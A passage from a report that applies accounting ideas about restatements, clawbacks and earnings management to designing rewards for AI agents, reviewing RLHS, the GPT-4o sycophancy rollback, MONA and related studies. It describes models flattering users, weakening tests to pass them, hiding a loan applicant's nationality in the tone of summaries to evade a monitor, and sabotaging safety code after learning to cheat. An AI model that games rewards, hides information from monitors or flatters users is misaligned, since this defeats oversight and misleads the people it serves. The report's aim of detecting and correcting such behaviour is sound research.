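| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, ratings were almost perfect, but most customers ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. The last row is encouraging because even a weak simulator removed most of the harm. Liang and colleagues explain that errors in the simulation are independent of what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to cause them.

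They then recruited 200 people online and gave each person one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used each version of a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Usual method (RLHF) | Simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
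|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have seen no useful difference between the two chatbots. First ratings also correlated with the actual benefit for the RLHS model, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the RLHF model, so RLHF, the usual method, had made users' first impressions a worse guide to quality.

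The evidence is strong for this kind of shopping but much weaker beyond it. The study used only ten scenarios, participants chose from a short menu of questions with prepared answers, and nobody spent their own money. Each requirement also had a correct answer in the product list. The consequences of choosing a degree or a medical treatment are much harder to simulate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage decisions would need a more adaptive method. The model used in place of human raters was also checked on only ten cases, though it agreed with the majority of people in all of them.

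Hindsight also shows only the consequences of the choice the user made. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said the $950 one was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the purchase looked like a success. The scoring rule gave the purchase 0.81 instead of 1, but a rater who never saw the cheaper dishwasher's features could not have noticed the difference.

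### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem with a product already in wide use. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked useful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

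Most automated evaluations before the release looked good, but none of those that could have delayed it measured sycophancy. In a trial, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault in those ratings.

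This case supports Liang and colleagues' argument but does not prove it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once. Some of the harm was also visible in the replies before anyone acted on them. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, particularly a thumbs-down, which usually means something went wrong. That fits the lower-of-cost-or-market rule, under which accountants recognize bad news sooner than good news.

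### Approving each step without waiting for the result

The evidence so far favours moving the reward closer to the outcome. The strongest argument against this is that an agent that learns from outcomes can learn how to corrupt them.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step reward hacking, such as a flattering reply, from multi-step hacking, in which an early action earns little but makes a later reward easier to get. For example, a coding agent might weaken a test at step 3 and pass it at step 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step 3 with the reward from step 10, so the agent learns to weaken tests even if no one notices the connection.

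Their method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. The difference lies in what each action aₜ should maximize:

ordinary training: rₜ + expected future rewards

MONA: rₜ + approvalₜ

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. It replaces future rewards, so nothing that happens at step 10 can reinforce the action at step 3. This works as long as the overseer sees no reason to prefer the weakened test to a proper one, even if the overseer does not recognize it as cheating.

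The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Potential-based shaping and process reward models also reward individual steps, but they usually leave the longer-term incentive in place.

### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, a language model received a programming problem, wrote tests for it and then wrote code. One reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, and another on whether the code passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were too simple and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model, which received the same feedback, got a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

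In the second experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using the nationality, but it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher, whose application was labelled for acceptance in the data, the summary described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the new summary included a warning about how little income was left after expenses. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using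 nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for twice the reward. Agents learned this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA. With random errors added to the approval, the agent had to plan somewhat further ahead to do the task at all, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which it did the task well without cheating.

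Farquhar and colleagues designed all three settings to contain a tempting multi-step hack, and the two with language models had only two steps each. The results show that the method works as intended when such a hack exists, but not how often one would arise in ordinary agent training.

### Keeping the outcome out of the approval

MONA depends on the overseer not seeing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues tested an alternative in the loan task. They gave the model's summary to a fixed copy of a model, let it make the decision, and used the result as the approval. The hacking returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality, without anyone intending it. The table lists the ways they describe of deciding on approval, from safest to least safe.

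| Basis of approval | What the agent can still exploit |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task after this action | Very little, but the agent is limited to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer's mistakes about a single step |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Hacks that the predictor expects to pay off but does not report |
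| The overseer finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator | Hints that lead the overseer to complete a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Everything that ordinary training allows |

A more accurate forecaster is therefore not always safer. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high score, and that forecast would reward the trick.

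RLHS is closest to the fourth row, since a simulated customer acts on the advice and the rater judges what follows. Farquhar and colleagues raise this objection to RLHS. They accept that hindsight can reduce sycophancy, but argue that for future systems more capable than people, it would be safer to keep the outcome out of the feedback and address sycophancy in other ways.

The disagreement is partly about which problem is more serious. MONA doesn't help with flattery, which takes only one step and may fool the overseer. RLHS addresses that problem but gives the agent a reason to influence whatever happens between its answer and the rating. In a short shopping conversation the agent can't influence much, and Liang and colleagues' study with real people is better evidence than a general worry about hindsight. The loan experiment is more relevant to an agent that works for days and can edit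 its own tests, logs or instructions.

### What MONA gives up

An overseer can only approve of actions that look promising. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so rewarding the outcome works better there. When the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that the overseer can't understand could be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer has no reliable way to tell which.

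MONA agents could still outperform their overseers, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but they would almost always earn less measured reward than agents with ordinary training. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve their monitoring first and not to use MONA on the systems of the time, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. The Qwen team later reduced shortcuts with a monitor, which supports improving monitoring first.

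Using an overseer also takes resources. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing perfect approval in the grid task with approval from a trained model. The model scored each action by estimating the chance that it belonged to intended behaviour and subtracting the chance that it belonged to a hack.

| | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
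| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released, and only the third is a new training run. It lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% may partly reflect the short training, but it does show that MONA's best results depended on an overseer with perfect judgement, which no real project has.

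### Choosing whose forecast to reward

The following choices are this report's own synthesis. They apply only when the result will come too late or not at all, because a reliable check of the settled outcome is better than any forecast.

| The task | What to reward | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that a user will act on | A rating given after real or simulated consequences | The agent's main influence is on the user's expectations |
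| Long work in which the agent can change the evidence | An overseer's approval of each step, with no later reward | The agent's main influence is on the outcome or its measurement |
| Many similar cases with known past results | A model's forecast based on those results | The forecast can use facts that the agent did not write |

Before using a forecast as a reward, a designer can test whether the agent influences it. One test is to change only the agent's description of the work, as Advani did with admissions of failure. If the forecast often changes, the forecaster should not see the agent's description.

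When an agent is trained to write code that is easy to maintain, a reviewer can read the finished change and predict how hard it will be to build on. Patel and colleagues' experiment suggests a form of simulated hindsight instead, in which a second agent gets a follow-on task now and the first is rewarded according to how well the second does. The loan experiment shows the danger, because the first agent might learn to leave hints that help only the second agent's model. Using several models and varying the follow-on tasks would make this harder. If the first agent also chose the tasks or wrote their tests, step-by-step approval would be safer.

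If some results do arrive eventually, the designer can combine them with forecasts. Suppose a forecast F is available at once for every attempt, and the designer follows a random share q of attempts until the true result Y is known. The other attempts earn F immediately. Each attempt in the sample earns nothing until it settles, and then earns

F + (Y − F)/q

The reward averages exactly Y over the random choice of sample, so the agent cannot gain by inflating F. If q is 10%, a sampled attempt that had a forecast of 0.9 but failed earns −8.1. In a batch of ten such failures, the one sampled earns −8.1 and the other nine earn 0.9 each, for a total of zero.

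Dividing by q follows the same logic as a result in accounting theory. Bonham (2019), in *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation*, describes the realization principle as a rule that tends to miss real gains, and mark-to-market accounting as one that tends to record false ones. When a rule misses gains, the owners can preserve the manager's incentive by paying more for the gains it does record, and they have to raise the pay more when gains are less likely to be recorded.

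The method has practical limits. Rewards as low as −8.1 make training noisy, and capping them to keep training stable restores some of the incentive to inflate forecasts. The agent must not be able to tell which attempts are in the sample. Using the sampled results also brings back the problem of training on outdated attempts.

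## Withdrawing credit that proved wrong

A maintainer may find a serious bug in March and trace it to a fix that earned an agent full credit in January. Careful checks and a settlement window make such cases rarer but won't prevent them all, so a designer needs a plan for credit already given in error. Accountants correct published figures in one of two ways, depending on why the figures were wrong.

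### Errors and changed estimates

Suppose a company reports a profit of 50 for 2025. In 2026 it discovers that it set aside 10 too little for warranty repairs on goods it sold in 2025. Without the correction, its 2026 profit would be 60. If the original estimate was reasonable, the company keeps the 2025 figure and reports 50 for 2026. If the estimate was an error, it restates the 2025 profit as 40 and reports 60 for 2026. The total over the two years is 100 either way.

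As in the Fluor and Austal cases, the choice depends on whether the company ignored reliable information available when it approved the accounts. Under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors*, this includes information the company should have obtained, and arithmetic mistakes and fraud both count as errors. American companies follow much the same distinction under ASC 250.

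When a company restates its old accounts, it redoes them as if the error had never happened, but without using hindsight. In the IASB's example, a company that miscalculated what it owes its employees for sick leave corrects the calculation but ignores the severe influenza season that came afterwards, because nobody could have allowed for it at the time. If the company lacks the data to correct older years, it starts from the earliest date it can.

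Companies can normally leave immaterial errors uncorrected, but an error made deliberately to present the results in a particular way breaches the standard, however small it is.

Restating the figures does not fix the process that produced them. The SEC (2024) found that weak controls at CPI Aerostructures, an aircraft-parts manufacturer, lasted from 2018 to 2023 and led to four restatements. Miscoded invoices caused one, and misapplying the American revenue standard caused another. Under the settlement, the company owed a $400,000 penalty only if it failed to fix its controls on time.

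### Which treatment a failed outcome deserves

Accounting rules don't cover agents, so applying the distinction to them is this report's own argument. For each failed outcome, a designer can ask whether the verifier could have detected the problem when it gave credit.

| What went wrong | Could the verifier have known? | Accounting treatment | Suggested treatment in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund went to the wrong account, and the payment records showed it | Yes | Error | Correct the reward, repair the verifier and recheck the other attempts it scored |
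| The customer reopened the ticket after three days because the answer did not work | No | Changed estimate | Correct the reward |
| The fix stopped working because another company changed its software a month later | No | Changed estimate | Leave the reward alone |

The analogy doesn't hold in the second row. Accountants exclude hindsight because restated accounts should show what a careful company would have reported at the time. A reward is meant to make good actions more common, and the customer's return is evidence about the agent's answer even though nobody could have seen it when the ticket closed. In training, the more useful test is whether the agent's choices made the failure more likely. The designer often can't tell whether they did, but if unrelated failures affect good and bad work equally, they only add noise.

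Designers also have to restore credit for outcomes wrongly judged to be failures. METR found that tests sometimes reject a sound fix. A designer who only withdraws credit from false successes will make the agent too cautious.

The rule on deliberate errors applies here in a modified form. A shortcut deserves correction however little extra reward it earns, whether or not the agent intended anything. Training makes whatever earns more reward more common, so a shortcut that earns only an extra 0.01 per attempt may soon appear in every attempt.

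### Taking back executives' pay

A restatement corrects a company's accounts, but managers keep the bonuses they earned on the old figures unless a clawback recovers them. The two main clawback provisions in American law are section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and Rule 10D-1, which the SEC adopted in 2022 under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who repays | The chief executive and chief financial officer | Current and former executive officers |
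| Trigger | A restatement that results from misconduct | A restatement of a material error, whatever the cause |
| Amount | Bonuses and other incentive or share-based pay from the 12 months after the wrong accounts came out, plus profits on share sales | Incentive pay above what the corrected figures would have earned |
| Who acts | The SEC | The company, which can lose its stock-exchange listing if it does not |

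For example, an executive whose bonus is 5% of annual profit receives $1 million on a reported profit of $20 million. If the company restates the profit to $14 million, Rule 10D-1 requires the executive to return $300,000. Under Section 304, the executive could have to return the whole $1 million if misconduct caused the restatement.

The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) argues that executives should return the extra pay regardless of fault, because correct accounts would never have produced it and so it belongs to the shareholders. The SEC also expected the rule to make executives take more care to prevent honest mistakes. Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule, which they considered too broad and too prescriptive, according to Cooley PubCo's *SEC adopts clawback rules [updated]* (2022).

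Several details of the rule make it harder to avoid. It covers the three financial years before the date the board concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that a restatement was necessary, so a board's delay does not shorten the executives' exposure. The company may not insure executives against the loss or reimburse them. The rule also covers "little r" restatements, which correct errors that were immaterial in the old accounts but would distort the current year's accounts if the company left them uncorrected or fixed them all at once. Some commenters on the proposal had worried that companies would understate the size of their errors to avoid recovering pay.

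Honest changes of estimate don't trigger the rule, so managers have a financial reason to describe an error as a change of estimate, the label Austal gave its write-back in 2016. The rule also doesn't cover salary, shares that vest only with time, or bonuses for subjective or operational goals.

Rule 10D-1 was still in force in early December 2026. Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) notes that SEC commissioners had raised clawbacks, among other subjects, for possible reconsideration around a meeting in June 2025. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on 13 November 2026, covers how companies disclose clawbacks but does not list Rule 10D-1 among the rules to amend. Existing disclosure duties continue for now. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) says that if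 the SEC adopted the changes in 2027, most companies would first have to apply them in 2029.

Companies rarely recover executive pay after correcting an error in their financial reports. The National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) reports that 235 companies flagged the correction of an error in their annual reports in 2025, and 8 invoked their clawback policies. *Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) gives figures of 142 and 4 for the first half of 2026. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) summarizes a separate survey by the pay consultant Mark Borges, which found that 19 of the 118 companies that had published the results of a recovery analysis had to recover pay. The total so far was $9.8 million, with a median of $193,000. One company waived repayment because it could not contact its former executives.

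These numbers don't show that the rule is failing, because many corrections have no effect on the measures that determine bonuses. They also cannot show how many errors went undetected, which matters a great deal for deterrence.

### Granite's deferred costs

Section 304 was applied in the case of Granite Construction, an American infrastructure builder. The SEC (2022) charged the company and Dale Swanberg, a senior vice president who ran one of its major subdivisions, with fraud. According to the complaint, Swanberg came under pressure from 2017 to turn around the subdivision's poor results while the expected costs of its construction projects were rising significantly. Recording those increases would have lowered the subdivision's revenue under percentage-of-completion accounting, and Swanberg allegedly put off doing so.

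Deferral works only while a project still has future costs to forecast. In mid-2019 several projects neared completion, and the group could no longer hold back the cost increases. Granite itself reported the problem to the SEC and redesigned its controls over cost forecasts. In 2021 it restated its accounts for 2017 to 2019.

Granite agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. James Roberts, the former chief executive, agreed to return more than $1.4 million, including $627,000 in cash and 27,527 shares. Two former chief financial officers, Laurel Krzeminski and Jigisha Desai, returned about $328,000 and $176,000. The SEC did not charge any of the three with misconduct. Section 304 applied because the restatement resulted from misconduct at the company, and the law does not require the misconduct to be the executive's own.

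Roberts received $1.4 million in pay on figures that were too high. Taking it back may seem harsh because Roberts was not accused of doing anything wrong, but a chief executive who may have to repay a bonus has a reason to question a subordinate's suspiciously good forecasts. For Swanberg, the SEC asked the court to order not only the return of any gains with interest but also civil penalties and a ban on serving as an officer or director. Repayment alone does little to deter someone who expects to get away with a false report most of the time.

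### Why repayment alone does not deter

Let g be what a false report gains over an honest one, and p the probability that somebody catches it. A cheat who is caught repays g and also pays a penalty F. The expected gain from cheating is

(1 − p)g − pF

The first term is the gain when nobody notices, and the second is the cost when somebody does. With repayment only, F is zero and the expected gain is (1 − p)g, which is positive whenever detection is less than certain. The worst that can happen is a return to the honest result. Cheating stops paying only when

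F ≥ g(1 − p)/p

| Chance of being caught | Smallest penalty beyond repayment |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11g |
| 50% | g |
| 25% | 3g |
| 10% | 9g |
| 5% | 19g |

If one false report in four is discovered, a cheat who is caught must therefore repay the gain and lose three times that amount in addition. The formula assumes that people care only about the average result. Executives may also fear disgrace or prison, so a smaller penalty can be enough to deter them. The formula fits reinforcement learning better, because training favours the policy with the highest average return.

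The method of following a random sample of attempts, described in the discussion of forecasts, already includes this penalty. If a tenth of attempts are sampled and a sampled attempt with a forecast of 0.9 fails, the method withdraws the 0.9 credit and subtracts a penalty of 9 × 0.9, which leaves a reward of −8.1.

Delay weakens a penalty. If the repayment and the penalty both arrive k steps after the false gain, the discount factor γ shrinks them by γᵏ, and the condition becomes

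F ≥ g(1 − pγᵏ)/(pγᵏ)

With γ at 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, γᵏ is about 0.37. At a 25% chance of detection, the required penalty rises from 3g to 9.9g. Even if the verifier catches every false claim, a penalty of at least 1.7g is needed on top of repayment. Similarly, an executive who repays a bonus after three years without interest has had free use of the money. For language models, developers typically set γ to 1, so delay within an episode has no effect.

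The end of the episode is a more serious problem, because the return includes only rewards received before then. A ticket that reopens three days later cannot affect it. The chance of catching such a failure is effectively zero, so no penalty is large enough to offset the false credit. The designer has to deduct the penalty from the attempt that earned that credit. Deducting it from the agent's next episode, which concerns a different ticket, would make the actions in that episode less likely, whatever they were. Because those actions had nothing to do with the penalty, the effect would average out to zero and only add noise to training.

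Large penalties also reduce the reward for true successes when the checker flags them by mistake. Suppose true and false successes both earn 1, the checker flags 25% of the false ones, and each flagged attempt loses 4 in total. False successes then earn nothing on average. If the checker also flags 2% of true successes, those earn an average of 0.92, which is tolerable. At 10% they earn 0.6, and at 25% they earn nothing. The many unrelated fixes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data on merged code showed that errors on that scale are realistic.

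People who face a penalty may also change how they cheat. Chan and co-authors (2015) found that firms that adopted clawbacks voluntarily, before Rule 10D-1 existed, then managed their earnings less through accounting adjustments and more through real business decisions. For example, a manager who cuts useful research spending in December raises that year's profit without putting a false number in the accounts, so there is nothing to restate and no bonus to recover. Firms that choose to adopt clawbacks may differ from firms that have to, so the size of the shift may be different under the mandatory rule.

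Penalties in training can have the same result. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, for example, the model learned to convey nationality through tone instead of stating it. This kind of shift lowers p, the chance of detection, so a penalty that was large enough at the start of training may be too small later. If p falls from 25% to 10%, the penalty has to triple.

### The update has already happened

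Deducting credit later does not restore an agent's old weights, because the update from a negative reward depends on the weights and the attempts at the time of the deduction. Withdrawing credit therefore differs from an executive repaying a bonus, which gives the company its money back.

A penalty may not produce an update in training methods that compare each attempt with its group's average. If the agent has come to use the false approach in 99% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight contain only false attempts. When all eight receive the same penalty, the weights don't change, however large the penalty is. If the checker catches only two of the eight, those two score below average and the other six score above it. The update then favours whatever distinguished the six from the two, which may only be that they were harder to catch.

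### What mistaken reward leaves behind

Mistaken reward can also change behaviour that it never directly rewarded. In Anthropic's 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing the coding tasks, for instance by sabotaging code meant for safety research. Further safety training on ordinary conversations restored good behaviour in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when the model worked as an agent. The researchers had deliberately made cheating likely, so the study shows that misbehaviour can spread in this way but doesn't measure how often it does.

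A natural safeguard would be to give the model good principles first. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They used character training to teach gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

In one experiment, researchers rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems and rewarded answers to them. The table shows how often models gave seriously harmful answers to new requests of this kind.

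| Model | After 60 training steps | After 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Without character training | 82% | About the same as the next row |
| With character training | 60% | About the same as the row above |
| With character training, and with the constitution still rewarded on some other prompts | Lower than 60% | 65% |

The model without character training had started at 8%. Character training therefore delayed the damage but did not prevent it, and continuing to reward good behaviour alongside the mistaken reward helped only somewhat. The character-trained models seemed to have retained their rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The model without character training produced such arguments before 34% of its harmful answers.

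The other experiment is closer to premature credit. Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, then gave them new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Character-trained models learned to cheat too. In some runs, about a quarter of each training step used questions that rewarded the model for following the constitution, including questions about not gaming a metric. This did not reduce cheating on the coding tasks. On one of the two benchmarks, automated monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

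The damage was narrower than in Anthropic's study. Extreme misbehaviour outside the rewarded tasks stayed close to zero, though models took somewhat more harmful actions in a test of agents under pressure. On single-turn writing tasks, character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model. Training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, which nobody had deliberately made exploitable, also increased lying in one test, so some side effects were not due to mistaken reward.

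The two studies differ in too many ways to say why only one found a wide spread. Khursheed and colleagues used one small model, trained only a small set of added weights, and made every coding task exploitable. They also kept the mistaken reward in place throughout, so their results don't show how well a model recovers once the reward is corrected. They did try the easiest repair on the models that had learned to give harmful answers, reminding them of the constitution in their instructions or at the start of their reasoning. Neither reminder brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level.

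### Penalty, retraining or an earlier checkpoint

A designer who finds false credit has to repair the verifier first, or more false credit will follow, much as CPI's weak controls led to one new error after another. The model then needs one of several treatments, which are compared below based on this text's own reasoning. In that comparison, a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training.

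| Repair | Main cost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training with a penalty for the false behaviour | Some extra training | Side effects, and versions of the behaviour that escape the check |
| Correct the stored rewards and train the current model on those attempts | Rechecking old attempts and updating on them | Side effects, and errors from training on another version's attempts |
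| Return to a checkpoint from before the false credit and train again | All the training since that checkpoint | Very little, if the checkpoint is early enough |

Continuing training with a penalty for the false approach is reasonable when the designer notices the problem early. If the approach appears in 10% of attempts, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one example of it, and nearly all of those also contain an attempt without it, so training can penalize the approach by comparing attempts within a group. This mostly fails once the approach appears in 99% of attempts, because most groups then contain nothing else to compare it with.

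Relabelling old attempts avoids the cost of producing new ones, which is often a large part of the cost of training agents that work for hours. But the current model may differ a great deal from the one that made the old attempts, which is also a problem with long settlement windows, so relabelling works best on recent attempts. It also works only if the evidence still exists. The designer can rescore a refund from the payment records, but not a web page that nobody saved.

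Returning to an earlier checkpoint is the only correction that comes close to a restatement, which treats the error as if it had never occurred. Suppose a run saves its weights every 100 steps, false credit begins at step 430, and the designer discovers it at step 800. Training restarts from step 400 and repeats 400 steps, which takes 3,600 GPU-hours at the 9 GPU-hours per step that Hu and colleagues reported for a small model. The gap between checkpoints accounts for 30 of the repeated steps and the delay in discovery for 370, so detecting the error sooner would avoid far more repetition than saving checkpoints more often. The agent also loses any useful skills it learned in those steps and has to relearn them.

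When repeating the run, the designer can reuse the early attempts from those 400 steps after correcting their rewards, because they came from a model close to the checkpoint. The later attempts came from a model that the false credit had already shaped, so the designer needs to replace them with new ones.

If the model is already in use, the designer can restore the previous release immediately and decide about training later. This protects users while the designer measures how often the wrongly credited behaviour appears in fresh attempts and whether the model now does worse on unrelated tests. If the behaviour is rare and the other tests look normal, continuing training with a corrected reward is probably enough. If the behaviour appears in most attempts, or the model has started to misbehave elsewhere, returning to the earlier checkpoint is worth the lost training. Anthropic's result is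 a reason to run these tests on agent tasks as well as conversations, because a repair can appear complete in one and fail in the other.

Withdrawing credit depends on records the designer has to start keeping before anything goes wrong. For each attempt, they need to include the reward, the evidence for it, and the versions of the model that made the attempt and the verifier that scored it. A company without old data restates its accounts from the earliest date it can, but a designer who can't tell when the false credit began may have to go back to the start of training.

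## Detecting that credit is being timed or inflated

A designer has to know when the false credit began in order to go back to a checkpoint from before it. Accounting researchers have spent decades looking for signs of mistimed profit in company figures. Applying those signs to a training run is this report's own argument, and some transfer better than others.

A manager can improve the figures by changing the record of the work, as with L3's unsent invoices, or by changing the work itself so that an accurate record looks better. Kellogg Insight's *Discounted Diapers and Stockpiles of Soup* describes research on soup makers that cut prices at the end of a reporting period to raise earnings. The sales are real, so the accounts are correct, but shoppers who stock up in one quarter presumably buy less in the next.

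### What executives admit to

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives. Among other things, they asked what the executives' companies might do, within accounting rules, if earnings looked likely to miss the target near the end of a quarter.

| Action | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and the like | 79.9% |
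| Delay a new project, even at a small loss of value | 55.3% |
| Record revenue now rather than next quarter, if either is justified | 40.4% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39.1% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 27.9% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% |

The executives were generally more willing to change business decisions than to adjust the accounts. One explained that auditors can question an accounting policy but can't easily challenge a real business decision. The survey followed the Enron scandal, though, so executives may have found it easier to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the accounts. Only about a tenth of those approached took part.

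Legal methods of hitting earnings targets can still be expensive. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006) concluded that companies destroy more value by trying to hit these targets than high-profile frauds had cost in the years before it.

Regulators have mostly pursued companies over how they recorded their results rather than how they obtained them. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, cites a 1996 study by Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney of SEC actions over inflated earnings. Revenue recognition accounted for 40% of the actions, and the study listed none over decisions about pricing, production or discretionary spending. The study long predates the revenue standards that took effect in 2018, so it can't show whether they made a difference. The SEC did object to how a company obtained its sales in a later case against Sunbeam,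 which had paid customers to order early.

An agent can falsify the record by claiming completion when the work isn't done or by editing a progress file. Inspecting the final state catches most of these cases. Inspection is much less effective when the agent changes how it does the work, such as by closing a ticket before the customer has tried the fix or skipping a slow test to finish sooner. In the first example, the ticket really is closed, so the final state looks correct.

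### Making too much to look profitable

Some changes to the work look harmless from outside. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of 1,000 a year, spends another 5 on each item, and sells 100 items at 16 each. If it makes 100 items, each costs 15 and the year's profit is 100. If it makes 200, the fixed costs are spread over twice as many items, so each costs 10 and the profit on the 100 it sells is 600. But the company has spent an extra 500 in cash on goods that sit unsold in a warehouse.

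Roychowdhury looked for overproduction, heavy discounting and spending cuts in 21,758 sets of annual accounts from 1987 to 2001 by estimating, for each industry and year, how much cash flow, production cost and discretionary spending a company with given sales would normally have. The table covers the 503 cases in which profit was above zero but less than 0.5% of assets, since these were the most likely to involve managers who had turned a small loss into a profit. It shows how far those companies departed from normal, as a percentage of assets.

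| | Compared with all other companies | Compared only with those within 7.5% of zero profit |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Discretionary spending | −5.9 | −1.8 |
| Production costs | +5.0 | +2.8 |

The choice of comparison group matters a lot, especially for discretionary spending, where more than two thirds of the difference disappears with the narrower group. Roychowdhury notes that this group probably contains more companies that had also managed their earnings, which would make the figures in the second column too small. Hard times could also explain the discounts and spending cuts, but hard times alone can't easily explain why companies that did slightly worse, and reported small losses, had smaller abnormal production costs.

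A designer can have an earlier version of the agent attempt the same tasks and compare the two versions on behavior that the reward doesn't count directly, such as how many files a coding agent reads before a fix and how often it runs the full tests. A drop in these measures may only mean that the agent has become more efficient, but if the attempts with less checking also fail more often later, the agent is probably skipping checks it needs.

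### Sales that arrive in time for the bonus

Manufacturers sell more at the end of their financial year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. In *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, Oyer was able to separate this pattern from ordinary seasonal demand because companies' financial years end in different months. Prices fell towards the year-end in many industries, but the price cuts did not explain the whole pattern. Company totals also don't show who was responsible, and Steenburgh notes in discussing Oyer's result that it could be salespeople or executives.

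Individual deals are more revealing. Software companies often pay commission at a rate that rises with the quarter's sales. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) gives a typical scale of 2% on sales of $100,000, 5% on $500,000, 8% on $1 million and up to 25% on $8 million. If each rate applies to the whole quarter's sales, a salesperson earns $50,000 by closing one $500,000 deal in each of two quarters, but $80,000 by closing both in the same quarter.

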